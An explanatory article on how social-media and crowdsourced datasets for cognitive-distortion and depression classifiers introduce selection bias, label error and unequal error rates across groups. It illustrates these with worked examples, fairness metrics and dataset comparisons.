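# Bias and representativeness in mental-health datasets from social media and crowdsourcing

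## What do these classifiers do, and what would make their data representative?

A cognitive distortion is a habitual pattern of negatively biased or illogical thinking, such as assuming that other people think badly of you. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a common form of psychotherapy, teaches people to notice such thoughts and test them against the facts. Since about 2004, researchers have written programs that look for distortions in text. Other programs estimate from a person's writing whether that person is depressed. Both kinds are trained on labelled examples, most of which are social-media posts, forum messages and sentences that crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) wrote or labelled. The people who wrote these texts may differ a good deal from those a clinic or an app later uses the program on, and the program may then make more mistakes about some of those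 people than about others.

The psychiatrist Aaron Beck described cognitive distortions in 1963, in a paper on thinking in depression. One of his types was selective abstraction, in which a person fixes on one detail, ignores everything else and judges the whole experience by it. David Burns, whom Beck had mentored, brought the idea to a wide public with the book *Feeling Good* in 1980. His list of ten types is still the usual starting point, although researchers share no single list. Sage, Keppens and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Survey of Cognitive Distortion Detection and Classification in NLP*, illustrate three common types with sentences much like these:

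- Catastrophising: "I forgot her birthday, and now she will never trust me again."
- Mind reading: "My friend hasn't answered my message, so he is obviously angry with me."
- All-or-nothing thinking: "I didn't pass my driving test at the first attempt, which makes me a total failure."

Each sentence draws a conclusion from an ordinary event that does not support it. But whether the conclusion is distorted depends partly on facts outside the sentence, because sometimes the friend who has not replied is in fact angry.

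Cognitive distortions also occur in people who are not ill. In *Exploring Profiles of Cognitive Distortions Associated with Mental Health Disorders*, Anikejeva and Sirts (2026) compared Reddit posts by users who had reported a psychiatric diagnosis with posts by similarly active users who had not written about mental health. Using a list of phrases compiled by mental-health professionals, they flagged 44.5% of the diagnosed users' posts and 28.5% of the others'. These levels mean little on their own, because the researchers set their cut-offs from the control group's posts, and a trained language model flagged only 9.4% and 2.5%. Both methods, however, flagged a larger share of the diagnosed users' posts. Distorted thinking is therefore more common among people who report a diagnosis, but finding it in a post is weak evidence that the writer has one.

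### Detection, classification and depression

A distortion classifier can perform detection, which determines whether a text contains a distortion, or classification, which names the type. Single-label classification allows exactly one type per text, while multi-label classification allows several. The invented sentence "I ruined the dinner, so they all think I'm useless and they'll never come back" contains both mind reading and fortune telling (predicting a bad outcome as if it were certain), so a single-label scheme has to omit one of them. Sage and colleagues consider multi-label classification closer to clinical reality, where distortions occur together.

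Models detect cognitive distortions much better than they classify them. Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025), in *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, trained the same language model for all three tasks on human-annotated questions that people had sent to therapists. It scored about 0.77 for detection, 0.38 for the single dominant type and 0.31 for multiple types, where 1 is perfect. Anikejeva and Sirts used the same collection of questions and got 0.75 for detection but only 0.07 to 0.08 for the exact types. They suspect they tuned their decision threshold too closely to the development data.

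Depression is a condition of a person, so a depression classifier's labels can't be judged from a single passage in the way annotators can at least try to judge whether a thought is distorted. The labels have to come from another source, such as a clinician's assessment, a score on the PHQ-9 (a nine-item self-report questionnaire on the severity of depressive symptoms), or a proxy label (a stand-in such as a public statement of diagnosis). Sage and colleagues cite work in which information about distortions improved depression detection. But most of the measurements of unequal error by race and gender concern depression classifiers, and distortion classifiers may not make more errors on the same groups.

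Sage and colleagues name four intended uses: chatbots, journaling tools, decision support for clinicians, and triage, which means sorting people by how urgently they need attention. Moderators of a support forum might also use a classifier to find the posts that most need an answer. The harm from an error depends on the use. A false alarm in a journaling app leads a user to read that a reasonable worry is a thinking error, while a miss in triage leaves someone in distress waiting longer than they should. *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) deals with emotional-support chatbots. Its labelling instructions call for one dominant distortion per person, and its scoring rules count it as a severe clinical error if the chatbot ignores signs of risk and keeps debating the person's thoughts.

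### Representative of whom?

People often call a dataset representative without saying what it represents. In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) traced the word through more than a century of use and found no single meaning. Some writers use it for a sample that is a scaled-down copy of a population, others for a typical case, and others for a collection that leaves no group out. Chasalow and Levy conclude that the word "can rarely stand alone" and that writers have to add what the data represent and in which respects.

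The natural reference point for a classifier's data is its target population, the people on whom someone intends to use it. Selection bias is a systematic difference between that population and the people or texts in the dataset. No sample can match its population in every respect, so someone has to choose which respects matter. For a text classifier, these plausibly include language, age, culture, severity of illness and the setting in which people write.

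Survey statisticians address selection bias by drawing people at random with known probabilities and using weights to correct for some groups' higher chance of selection. That correction is not available here because nobody knows the probability that a given patient will post on Reddit, let alone write the sentence that puts them in a dataset. Collecting more posts does not solve this problem. Chasalow and Levy recall the failure of the *Literary Digest* polls in the 1936 American election, which the pollster George Gallup blamed on misplaced faith in sample size.

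Anikejeva and Sirts used a Reddit collection whose compilers found diagnosed users by searching for statements such as "I was officially diagnosed with OCD last year". The compilers left out those users' posts about mental health so that a classifier could not identify them by topic alone. Anikejeva and Sirts kept only posts in English and removed everyone who reported more than one condition. They ended up with 3,647 users in the depression group, 441 with schizophrenia and 183 with an eating disorder.

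Even if this were a perfect sample of English-speaking Reddit users who announce exactly one diagnosis, it would suit a study of how those users write but would not represent a clinic's patients. It leaves out patients who do not use Reddit, who write in another language, or who tell nobody about their diagnosis, as well as those with two conditions at once, who are common in clinics. It also leaves out the passages in which users discuss their own distress. The filter suited the researchers' purpose, which was to compare clearly separated diagnostic groups, but it would damage a training set for clinical use.

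Regulators also define representativeness by intended use. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) drafts common principles for national authorities. Under its *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), the data for training, testing and monitoring should sufficiently cover the relevant characteristics of the intended patients, such as age, sex, race, location and medical condition, and the environment in which they will use the device. The European Union's AI Act has a comparable rule for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, their data must be "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose, with attention to the groups on whom the system will be used. This rule does not apply yet, because the EU has deferred the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according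 to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026).

### Three sources of unequal error

Collecting more data from a neglected group does not always fix a classifier's unequal errors. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, illustrate this with two invented engineers. One has a smile detector that misses more smiles on women's faces, and she narrows the gap by adding pictures of women. The other has a program that underrates female job candidates. Adding data on more women doesn't help him, because his labels are ratings by human assessors who also underrated women. Suresh and Guttag distinguish six sources of harm, three of which matter most for text classifiers.

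One kind of bias, which Suresh and Guttag call representation bias, occurs when a dataset has too few examples from some part of the population for a program to learn about that part reliably. Even a statistically representative dataset, with no selection bias, can have this problem. If a group makes up 5% of the target population, it will make up about 5% of a representative sample, which may be too few examples to learn from.

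Another source of bias is how people label the texts, which Suresh and Guttag treat under measurement bias. A label error is a difference between the label in the dataset and the label that a sound assessment would give. Random errors largely cancel out with enough data, but errors that fall more heavily on one group do not, and the classifier learns them as if they were correct. For example, a customer might write, "The guard thinks I'm here to steal." An annotator who has never been followed around a shop may label this as mind reading, while another might take it as a plain report of what happens. If most annotators lack that experience, collecting more posts from such customers will only add more wrong labels.

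The last question is whether the same words mean the same thing in different groups. Suresh and Guttag use the term aggregation bias for cases where one model serves groups in which the relation between input and label differs. For text X and correct label Y, this means that P(Y | X) varies between groups. Their medical example is HbA1c, a blood measure for diabetes whose levels differ in complex ways across ethnicities and sexes. In text, "I'm literally dying" may be a joke in a teenager's message and an expression of fear in an older patient's letter. A program that receives only the words will misclassify some of these people, even if the data fully represent every group and every label is correct.

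A single dataset can have all three problems at once, and the error rates alone do not tell them apart.

### Counting the errors

In this invented example, a distortion classifier labels 1,000 texts from each of two groups. In each group, 100 texts contain a distortion (the true cases) and 900 do not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged | 80 | 40 |
| True cases missed | 20 | 60 |
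| Non-cases wrongly flagged | 70 | 30 |
| Non-cases correctly passed over | 830 | 870 |
| Accuracy | 91% | 91% |
| Precision | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| F1 score | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 7.8% | 3.3% |

Accuracy is the share of all texts that the classifier gets right, and is identical in the two groups. It is a poor measure when true cases are rare, because a program that never flagged anything would reach 90% here. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are true cases, 80 out of 150 in group A. Recall is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, 80 out of 100. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. The false negative rate is the share of true cases missed, or 1 minus recall, and the false positive rate is the share of non-cases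 wrongly flagged, 70 out of 900 in group A.

The classifier misses three times as many people in group B as in group A, but a clinician who sees only the flagged texts would have no reason to suspect it. The 60 missed texts never reach her, and the flags for group B are right slightly more often than those for group A. Pooling the groups can also hide the gap, because if group B supplied only one text in twenty, overall recall would be 78%, close to the figure for group A alone. In IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), regulators advise manufacturers to track performance for clinically relevant subgroups as well as in aggregate, where feasible.

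Studies of distortion classifiers mostly report F1, and Sage and colleagues complain that many do not say which version. Macro F1 gives each type of distortion equal weight, while weighted F1 gives common types more weight, so a classifier can fail completely on a rare type with little effect on its weighted F1.

Kappa measures agreement between annotators after subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

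κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators each label 10% of texts as distorted at random, they will agree on 82% of the texts (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). If they actually agree on 91%, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.5. Sharma and colleagues apply the same correction to F1 scores. Guessing in proportion to how often each label occurs would score about 0.52 on their detection task and 0.17 on the single-type task. The correction lowers the model's scores from 0.77 to 0.52 for detection and from 0.38 to 0.26 for single types. The gap between the tasks narrows, but naming the type remains harder.

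What counts as equal treatment, in terms of these rates? Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalised odds, the condition that both error rates are the same in every group. Formally, for true cases and for non-cases alike,

Pr(flagged | group A, true status) = Pr(flagged | group B, true status)

The classifier in the table violates both parts of this condition, since group B has more missed cases and group A has more false alarms. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which applies only to the people who qualify for the better outcome. If a flag leads to help, equal opportunity requires equal false negative rates. Neither condition requires the program to flag the same share of each group, which would make little sense where one group really has more cases. Meeting these conditions doesn't make a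 classifier good, since a program that flags nobody satisfies both.

Both conditions also assume that true status is known, so label errors can make them unreliable. Suppose annotators had recognised only 50 of the 100 true cases in group B, and the classifier flagged 40 of those 50 and none of the others. Its false negative rate in group B, measured against the dataset's labels, would be 20%, the same as in group A, even though it missed 60 of the 100 true cases.

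## Who ends up in social-media datasets, and who is left out?

In early studies of depression on Twitter, researchers recruited people online and asked them to complete an established depression questionnaire and share their public tweets. This gave every participant a score but reached few people. In *Quantifying Mental Health Signals in Twitter*, Coppersmith, Dredze and Harman (2014) instead searched for tweets with phrases such as "I was diagnosed with depression", read the matches, and counted the writers who seemed sincere as cases. After checking only half of the matching depression tweets, they had 441 people, compared with 117 from an earlier survey.

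Researchers have since used versions of this self-disclosure method to build many of the largest datasets for depression classifiers, as well as the Reddit collection that Anikejeva and Sirts analysed. Each step of the method removes some depressed people, and those who remain are not a random sample.

### From platform to dataset

Choosing a platform already excludes most people. *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025), a Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 American adults, found that 26% use Reddit and 21% use X, formerly Twitter. About four in ten college graduates use Reddit, compared with 15% of people with a high-school education or less. On X, 15% of men are daily users, compared with 6% of women and 4% of people aged 65 or over. Audiences also change quickly. In 2023 Democrats were more likely than Republicans to use X, but by 2025 Republicans were more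 likely to use it. A dataset of tweets from 2013 therefore comes from a different group of people than those who use X now.

The phrase search next selects people who have received a diagnosis and announced it publicly in words the search recognises. In eRisk, a widely used Reddit collection, "I was diagnosed with depression" counts but "I have depression" does not, according to *A Psychologically Informed Part-of-Speech Analysis of Depression in Social Media* (2021). The search therefore misses people who keep their illness private and people whom no clinician has assessed. This second exclusion affects some groups more than others. *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze, 2021) cites earlier findings that Black and Hispanic Americans are less likely than White Americans to be treated for depression.

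The strict wording does keep false matches down. Cohan, Soldaini and colleagues (2018) built *SMHD*, a Reddit dataset covering nine conditions. They checked 500 posts that their diagnosis patterns had matched and found 18 errors, a precision of 96.4%. They also report a recall of 84%, but this is the share of posts announcing a diagnosis that the patterns found. Nobody knows what share of depressed Reddit users such a search reaches.

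Some teams then check the matches by hand. In *Depression and Self-Harm Risk Assessment in Online Forums*, Yates, Cohan and Goharian (2017) had three laypeople read each diagnosis post and kept the writer if at least two agreed that the writer was claiming a diagnosis. The usual false matches were hypotheticals ("if I was diagnosed with depression"), denials, and quotations of someone else. Annotators can remove these, but they cannot tell whether a sincere-sounding claim is true. They may also discard a real case if they mistake a wry announcement for a joke.

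Classifiers need a fair amount of text per person, so researchers set a minimum number of posts, which excludes people who mostly read. Cohan and colleagues required at least 50 posts on subjects other than mental health, because they deleted everything diagnosed users had written about mental health. Someone who opened an account only to ask a depression forum for help would not qualify.

Language filters also leave people out. Coppersmith and colleagues dropped every user whose tweets were less than 75% English according to an automatic detector. For *MindSET*, a more recent Reddit dataset, Mankarious, Zirikly and colleagues (2025) deleted individual posts that a detector classed as non-English. A bilingual user who writes half her posts in Spanish would be missing from the Twitter data and would appear in MindSET with only her English posts. If a detector mistakes dialect spelling for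 a foreign language, it also removes people who write in English. Mankarious and colleagues also deleted posts that Reddit had flagged as adult or that contained any of 238 sexual terms, which removed 9.68% of the diagnosed users' data and 6.14% of the controls' data. A word list like this may remove accounts of sexual abuse along with pornography.

| Dataset | Source of posts | Minimum posts per diagnosed user | Controls | Diagnosed users |
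|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coppersmith and colleagues | Twitter, 2008–2013 | 25 | Random users | 441 with depression |
| Yates and colleagues | Reddit, 2006–2016 | 100 before the diagnosis post | No mental-health forum or term; matched on forums and activity | 9,210 with depression |
| Cohan and colleagues | Reddit, 2006–2017 | 50 on other subjects | No mental-health forum or term; matched on forums and activity | 20,406 with any of nine conditions |
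| Mankarious and colleagues | Reddit, 2018–2024 | 35 | No mental-health content; matched on activity | 6,530 with depression |

### How a gap in disclosure becomes a gap in the data

Suppose groups A and B each have 100,000 users on a platform, and 10% of each group are depressed. There are then 10,000 depressed people in each. If 4% of those in group A disclose a diagnosis and 1% of those in group B do, the search finds 400 people from A and 100 from B. Group A makes up 80% of the depressed sample, although it has exactly half of the depressed people. In general, with group size n, prevalence p and disclosure rate d,

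share of A = n_A p_A d_A / (n_A p_A d_A + n_B p_B d_B)

When the two groups are equal in size and prevalence, those terms cancel and the share is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8. Searching ten times as many users would yield 4,000 and 1,000 people, but the share would still be 80%.

A fourfold gap in disclosure can come from two twofold gaps, one in access to care and one in willingness to talk about a diagnosis. If half of the depressed people in A have a diagnosis and 8% of them announce it, then 4% of all depressed people in A disclose one. If a quarter of the depressed people in B have a diagnosis and 4% of them announce it, the share is 1%. Further gaps in platform use, posting or language would multiply in the same way.

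The choice of controls can make this worse. Suppose the compilers add 500 random users as controls, about 250 from each group. In the finished dataset, 400 of the 650 people from A are labelled "depressed" (62%), but only 100 of the 350 from B (29%), although the true rate is 10% in both groups. A classifier can then improve its score by treating group A's slang and favourite subjects as signs of depression, which would produce more false alarms in A and more missed cases in B. Matching the controls to the cases by group, with 400 from A and 100 from B, removes this shortcut but adds no examples of depressed people from B.

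To match controls by demographic group, dataset compilers need to know each user's group, which social-media profiles seldom state. Aguirre and colleagues examined two Twitter datasets. The compilers of one had used a program to infer users' age and gender, and matched controls on these but not on race. Hispanic users were under-represented in both datasets.

### The depressed people among the controls

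Most depressed people who are excluded at the disclosure step are still on the platform, where compilers may pick them as healthy controls. Coppersmith and colleagues drew 10,000 random usernames and kept the 5,728 that passed their filters for language and number of tweets. They did not try to remove people with a mental illness and expected that hundreds remained. Aguirre and colleagues cite an estimate that 8.1% of American adults have major depression at any given time. At that rate, about 460 of the 5,728 would be depressed.

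A classifier trained on these hidden cases learns that some depressed people's writing is healthy, and when it correctly flags such a case in testing, the result counts as an error. A perfect depression classifier would flag all 460, so its measured false positive rate would be 8% even though the true rate is zero.

Label errors also affect the two groups unequally. In the example with 500 random controls, about 24 of the 250 controls from A and 25 of the 250 from B are depressed. The dataset therefore contains 424 depressed people from A, 6% of whom are mislabelled as controls, and 125 from B, 20% of whom are mislabelled. The classifier is trained on fewer recognised cases from B, the group that discloses less, and is trained to treat a larger share of B's depressed members as not depressed.

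Later compilers tried to remove hidden cases from the controls. Yates and colleagues accepted only people who had never posted in a mental-health forum and never used a term related to depression or mental health. This probably removes many hidden cases, but *Emotion Granularity from Text* (2024), which uses a Twitter dataset with a similar rule, notes that the rule cannot guarantee that controls have no diagnosis. It misses depressed people who never mention the subject, whom the phrase search also missed.

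Strict exclusion also removes many healthy people who mention mental health. Cohan and colleagues found that diagnosed users were more likely than controls to use words such as "depressed" in almost every forum, even one about politics. Removing everyone who had ever used such a word left so few controls that only 20,406 of the 36,948 diagnosed users could get the intended nine matches each. They put the rest in a secondary dataset. The remaining controls are also unusual, since they may have posted for years without once writing "depressed" or "diagnosis". A classifier that separates them from diagnosed users has not been tested on people like a healthy woman who writes about her father's depression, whose posts it would have to classify in practice.

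### How common these choices are

In *Machine Learning Approaches for Mental Illness Detection on Social Media*, Cao, Dai and colleagues (2024) reviewed 47 studies, most of them on depression. They report that 63.8% used Twitter, 23.5% Reddit and 8.5% Facebook. These percentages do not quite match their counts of 32, 8 and 7 studies, perhaps because some studies used several platforms, but Twitter was the most common by either measure. About 80% of the studies used non-probability sampling, such as keyword searches or ready-made datasets, and over 90% used English text. Only about a third reported where their users lived. None had a sample that fully represented social-media users, a limitation acknowledged in most of them.

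The figure for English is probably somewhat too high for the field as a whole, since Cao and colleagues considered only papers published in English. Still, datasets in other languages are often small. *Large Language Models for Mental Health* (2026) lists a Bengali depression dataset of 1,100 posts and a Thai suicide-detection dataset of 2,200 tweets with no expert labels. It also names Twitter as the main source for languages with little presence online, so datasets in those languages add new speakers, but often from the same platform.

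A large exception is *MATCHA* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), which collected 1.8 million posts from 46,025 users of Weibo, a Chinese platform, including people from communities devoted to seven disorders. The differences between Weibo and Twitter were often larger than those between disorders. The platforms differ in language, culture and design, so the comparison cannot show which matters most. But it does suggest that pooling posts from both without balancing the disorders could produce a classifier that mainly recognises the platform.

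Data from outside social media have some of the same gaps. *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media* (Puspo, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) covers 45 datasets of free text from sources such as clinical interviews, health records, essays and support forums. English accounts for 62.2% of them and Chinese for 17.8%, though the reviewers searched only in English. Depression appears in 33 datasets and anxiety, the next most common condition, in 12. These datasets do have advantages, since many of the labels come from clinicians or standard questionnaires, and more than half of the datasets record age and gender. However, none of the English datasets that anyone can download comes from a clinic, so a researcher without a hospital agreement is likely to go back to social media.

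### What researchers can still collect

Social-media data have also become harder to get. For years, researchers downloaded posts for free through a platform's API, an interface that lets a program request data directly. Twitter withdrew free API access for academics in 2023 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Reddit then introduced similar restrictions, according to *Post-Post-API Age* (2025).

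This has largely stopped researchers from collecting new Twitter data. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a review from a neighbouring field, describes research on the platform as limited to old datasets, and adds that the company threatened to sue researchers who did not delete theirs. Anyone who now trains a depression classifier on the dataset by Coppersmith and colleagues is using tweets at least 13 years old. Researchers also cannot easily correct an old dataset by going back to Twitter to add people from an underrepresented group.

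Reddit's restrictions have made older datasets harder to obtain. Yates and colleagues and Cohan and colleagues both drew on Pushshift, an archive of Reddit posts. Mankarious and colleagues report that datasets built from Pushshift are no longer shared because it closed, which SMHD's creators confirmed to them. Other teams therefore can't easily check who was in those datasets. New Reddit datasets are still possible, since Mankarious and colleagues built MindSET from another archive, Arctic Shift.

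The EU's Digital Services Act may reopen some access, because Article 40 lets vetted researchers request non-public data from very large platforms. In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to meet its duties on transparency and researcher access, and gave the company six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026). Reddit joined the list of very large platforms in August (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

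Platforms can also limit which posts researchers get through official access. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compared the posts that Instagram showed to a set of test accounts with those that researchers could have retrieved. For much of the study, Meta gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, which would have excluded 49.35% of the posts shown to the test accounts. Meta has since changed its thresholds. Such a rule would especially damage mental-health data, because few people who write about their own depression have 25,000 followers. Another platform's research API leaves out everyone under 18, which removed under 1% of the posts in the test but would rule out any dataset of teenagers.

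A British taskforce report with Boutopoulou as lead author recommends three other ways to get data: clearer rules for collecting public posts with software, an independent body that passes platform data to researchers, and data donation, in which users hand over their own records. With donation, researchers could ask each person for a PHQ-9 score, age and ethnicity, and so include depressed people who have no diagnosis or have never disclosed one. But donation would have the same main drawback as the early Twitter surveys, because the dataset could include only people who agreed to take part.

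## What are cognitive-distortion datasets made of?

A phrase search can't find distorted thoughts the way it finds people who announce a diagnosis, because almost nobody names the distortion, such as mind reading, when they write a distorted thought. The first distortion classifier, from 2004, used 261 clear and polished sentences from psychology books. Later teams asked annotators to look for distortions in existing texts, paid people to write distorted thoughts, or had a language model write them.

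Sage and colleagues list 25 datasets in their survey of 38 studies. The table describes eleven of them.

| Dataset | Language | Texts | Source and writers | Labels from | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TherapistQA | English | about 2,530 | Questions to therapists, original site unknown | Non-experts | Public |
| CrowdDist | English | 7,666 | Crowdworkers recalling their own thoughts | Type assigned to the writer | Private |
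| MH-C | English | 1,164 | College students' online therapy journals | Psychology undergraduates | Private |
| MH-D | English | 1,799 | College students' online therapy journals | Psychology undergraduates | Private |
| PatternReframe | English | 9,688 | Crowdworkers writing as invented characters | Other crowdworkers | Public |
| Thinking Trap | English | 300 | Crowdworkers (180), visitors to a mental-health website (120) | Practitioners and graduate students | Public |
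| C2D2 | Mandarin | 7,500 | Crowdworkers | Crowdworkers | On request |
| SocialCD-3K | Mandarin | 3,407 | Weibo users | Annotators with some subject knowledge | Public |
| Arabic tweets | Arabic | 9,250 | Twitter users | Non-experts | Private |
| KoACD | Korean | 108,717 | Adolescents on a question-and-answer site, plus generated text | Language models | On request |
| Clinical text messages | English | 7,436 | Patients texting with therapists | Experts | Private |

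Of the 25 datasets, 19 (76%) are in English, three are in Mandarin, and Arabic, German and Korean have one each. *Signs of Struggle* (2025) adds Dutch, with posts from a moderated forum for children and adolescents, although its annotators labelled only 450 of 37,691 posts. If we count texts instead of datasets, the English share falls to about 28% because of two very large collections: KoACD, labelled by language models, and a set of German psychotherapy transcripts, labelled using a word list. About 77% of the texts that people labelled are in English.

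Only eight of the 25 datasets are public. Among the English ones, PatternReframe consists of thoughts written on request, one set comes from GPT-4, one mixes real and staged therapy conversations, and two have no more than 300 thoughts each. A researcher who wants a few thousand texts that English speakers wrote for their own reasons is therefore likely to choose TherapistQA.

The clinical text messages are closest to what a therapist would read. *Identifying Distorted Thinking in Patient-Therapist Text Message Exchanges* (Lybarger, Tauscher and colleagues, 2022) looks for six types of distortion in them, but other researchers can't access the messages for privacy reasons.

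### Collecting a thought and commissioning one

Researchers collect some of the texts in cognitive-distortion datasets, such as journal entries and forum posts, and annotators then decide whether each one expresses a distorted thought. They commission other texts by choosing a type of distortion and asking someone to write an example, so the label exists before the text.

CrowdDist consists of commissioned writing. Shickel, Siegel and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection and Classification of Cognitive Distortions in Mental Health Text*, recruited 1,788 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The researchers divided 15 types of distortion into three sets of five and randomly assigned each worker one set. For each type, the worker read a short description and then wrote two or three sentences about a real occasion when they had thought that way. The job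 took about 15 minutes and paid $1. The workers wrote 8,940 passages, and the researchers kept 7,666 after removing irrelevant answers.

The task affects how people write down their memories, even though the memories may well be genuine. A worker must recognise a past thought as an example of the description before answering. Someone who is mind reading right now might write "She's bored with me", while someone recalling the thought for a researcher is more likely to write "I assumed she was bored with me", where "assumed" reveals the type of distortion.

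This explanation fits the words that most influenced Shickel and colleagues' classifier. They include "assume", "assumed" and "convinced" for mind reading, "blame" and "blamed" for blaming, and "unfair" for the fallacy of fairness (expecting life to meet one's own standard of fairness). People also use these words without a prompt, but a worker who has just read a description of blaming has an extra reason to write "blame". Shickel and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts may have produced text unlike what people write "in the wild".

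Workers wrote the thoughts in PatternReframe for invented characters rather than reporting their own. Maddela, Ung and colleagues (2023), in *Training Models to Generate, Recognize, and Reframe Unhelpful Thoughts*, gave each worker a persona (a few sentences about a character) and one of ten types of distortion, and asked for a thought that fitted both. One persona is a woman with a pastor for a husband, two children and curly dark hair. The thought written for her is that everyone will make jokes about her because her hair is curly and dark. It repeats a line of the persona and adds a distortion, but mentions no event that might have made her worry.

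Quality control probably made the thoughts more explicit still. Five other workers ticked every type of distortion they saw in each thought, and the researchers discarded thoughts that most of the five marked as irrelevant or nonsensical. To join the final pool of 524 workers, people had to complete at least five writing tasks and have other workers approve at least 80% of what they wrote. This keeps out careless work but favours writers whose distortions are obvious to a stranger. The thoughts average only 19 words, which leaves little room for the circumstances that might make a worry reasonable.

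Clear examples of this sort are easy to recognise. In *Crowdsourcing Collective Emotional Intelligence*, Morris and Picard (2012) gave 73 Mechanical Turk workers a brief tutorial and asked them to sort 32 short statements into distorted and undistorted. The workers got 89% right. However, the distorted statements came from therapy books and handouts, while the undistorted ones were real problems that other workers had submitted, so the workers may have partly been telling textbook prose from ordinary prose. In TherapistQA, by contrast, two annotators agreed only 61% of the time on whether a question contained a distortion.

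### An artificial mix of types

Researchers who commission thoughts also decide how common each type will be. Shickel and colleagues aimed for equal numbers in CrowdDist, and Maddela and colleagues ended up with between 921 and 1,024 thoughts of each type. In real writing, some types are much more common than others. Shickel and colleagues also built two datasets, MH-C and MH-D, from the journals of college students using an online therapy service for anxiety and depression. The table compares CrowdDist with MH-C, the one with labels for specific types. The F1 scores come from separate classifiers, each trained and tested on its own dataset.

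| Type | Share of CrowdDist | Share of journals | F1, CrowdDist | F1, journals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (seeing only the negative details) | 7.1% | 33.2% | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Mind reading | 7.1% | 22.3% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Emotional reasoning (taking feelings as facts) | 6.5% | 16.1% | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| All-or-nothing thinking | 6.5% | 10.6% | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Blaming | 6.4% | 2.0% | 0.74 | 0.00 |
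| Fallacy of fairness | 6.5% | 0.1% | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| Being right (needing to prove oneself correct) | 7.0% | 0% | 0.75 | – |
| All 15 types (weighted) | 100% | 100% | 0.68 | 0.45 |

The five types with the highest classification scores in CrowdDist make up a third of that dataset but less than 4% of the journal passages. A good overall score on CrowdDist therefore depends partly on types that a therapist would seldom see in these journals.

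Neither classifier was tested on the other's data, so the drop from 0.68 to 0.45 does not measure how well a classifier trained on crowdworkers performs on patients. Some of the drop is due to the journal dataset being smaller and having many rare distortion types. For filtering and mind reading, which have hundreds of examples in both datasets, the gaps are smaller, at 0.16 and 0.09. Differences in the writing itself may explain part of the remaining gap. Shickel and colleagues also trained a model on CrowdDist and then on the journals, but this did not significantly improve the results.

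An even mix also gives a classifier the wrong expectations. Suppose the words of a passage are three times as likely to come from someone who is blaming as from someone who is filtering. By Bayes' rule,

odds of blaming to filtering = 3 × (number of blaming texts / number of filtering texts)

With CrowdDist's numbers, the odds of blaming over filtering are 3 × 494/545, or about 2.7 to 1, so blaming is the better guess. With the journals' numbers, the odds are 3 × 23/386, or about 0.18 to 1, so filtering is more than five times as likely as blaming. A classifier that has learned CrowdDist's proportions would therefore get this passage wrong even if patients and crowdworkers expressed both distortions in the same words.

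The mix in the journal data isn't entirely natural either. Shickel and colleagues kept a passage in MH-C only if most of the four annotators chose the same type, which removed ambiguous passages. Real entries also contained what the researchers call cascades, where one distorted thought leads to another and a single response holds two or more. They did not see cascades in the crowdworkers' answers, because the instructions asked for one type at a time.

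Commissioned datasets can also lack undistorted text. CrowdDist has none, so it is not enough on its own to train a classifier to detect distortions. Maddela and colleagues had to construct their negative examples. Some are lines of small talk from the dialogue dataset that supplied the personas, and others are distorted thoughts paired with the wrong persona. A classifier can learn to separate small talk from distorted thoughts without being trained on the harder case of justified negative thoughts.

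Collected text can also contain too few undistorted examples. In MH-D, the journal dataset for detection, 89% of the passages are distorted, partly because many entries come from logs in which students recorded their anxiety. Shickel and colleagues' classifier reached a weighted F1 of 0.88 on it, but flagging every passage would score 0.84. The classifier wrongly flagged 71% of the undistorted passages. One passage that annotators labelled undistorted was by a student who had just learned of a grandfather's death and was worried about how the family would cope.

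### Who are the writers?

Researchers have published little about the crowdworkers who wrote these thoughts. Shickel and colleagues accepted only workers with at least 95% of their previous assignments approved, which is a test of reliability. Maddela and colleagues used workers who lived in the United States and wrote in English. They call these workers "reasonably diverse", citing a study of Mechanical Turk's demographics, but warn that the workers' thoughts may not reflect those of people in other cultures. They also point out that paid workers are not writing about situations that matter to them.

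Neither team selected workers by their mental health. The recruitment that Shickel and colleagues describe did not exclude people with depression, although their discussion of the results contrasts "healthy individuals" with patients. If major depression were as common among the 1,788 workers as the 8.1% estimated for American adults, about 145 of them would have had it, though the true number could be higher or lower. A PHQ-9 questionnaire alongside the writing task would have shown which passages came from people with symptoms and whether those passages differed from the rest.

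*Cognitive Reframing of Negative Thoughts through Human-Language Model Interaction* (Sharma, Rushton and colleagues, 2023) builds the Thinking Trap dataset from two sources. The researchers took 180 thoughts from an earlier Mechanical Turk dataset but worried that these would not cover the range of problems people face, so they added 120 from visitors to the website of Mental Health America, a US organisation whose site many people use to screen themselves for mental illness. The visitors were all adults, and they described thoughts that were troubling them at the time.

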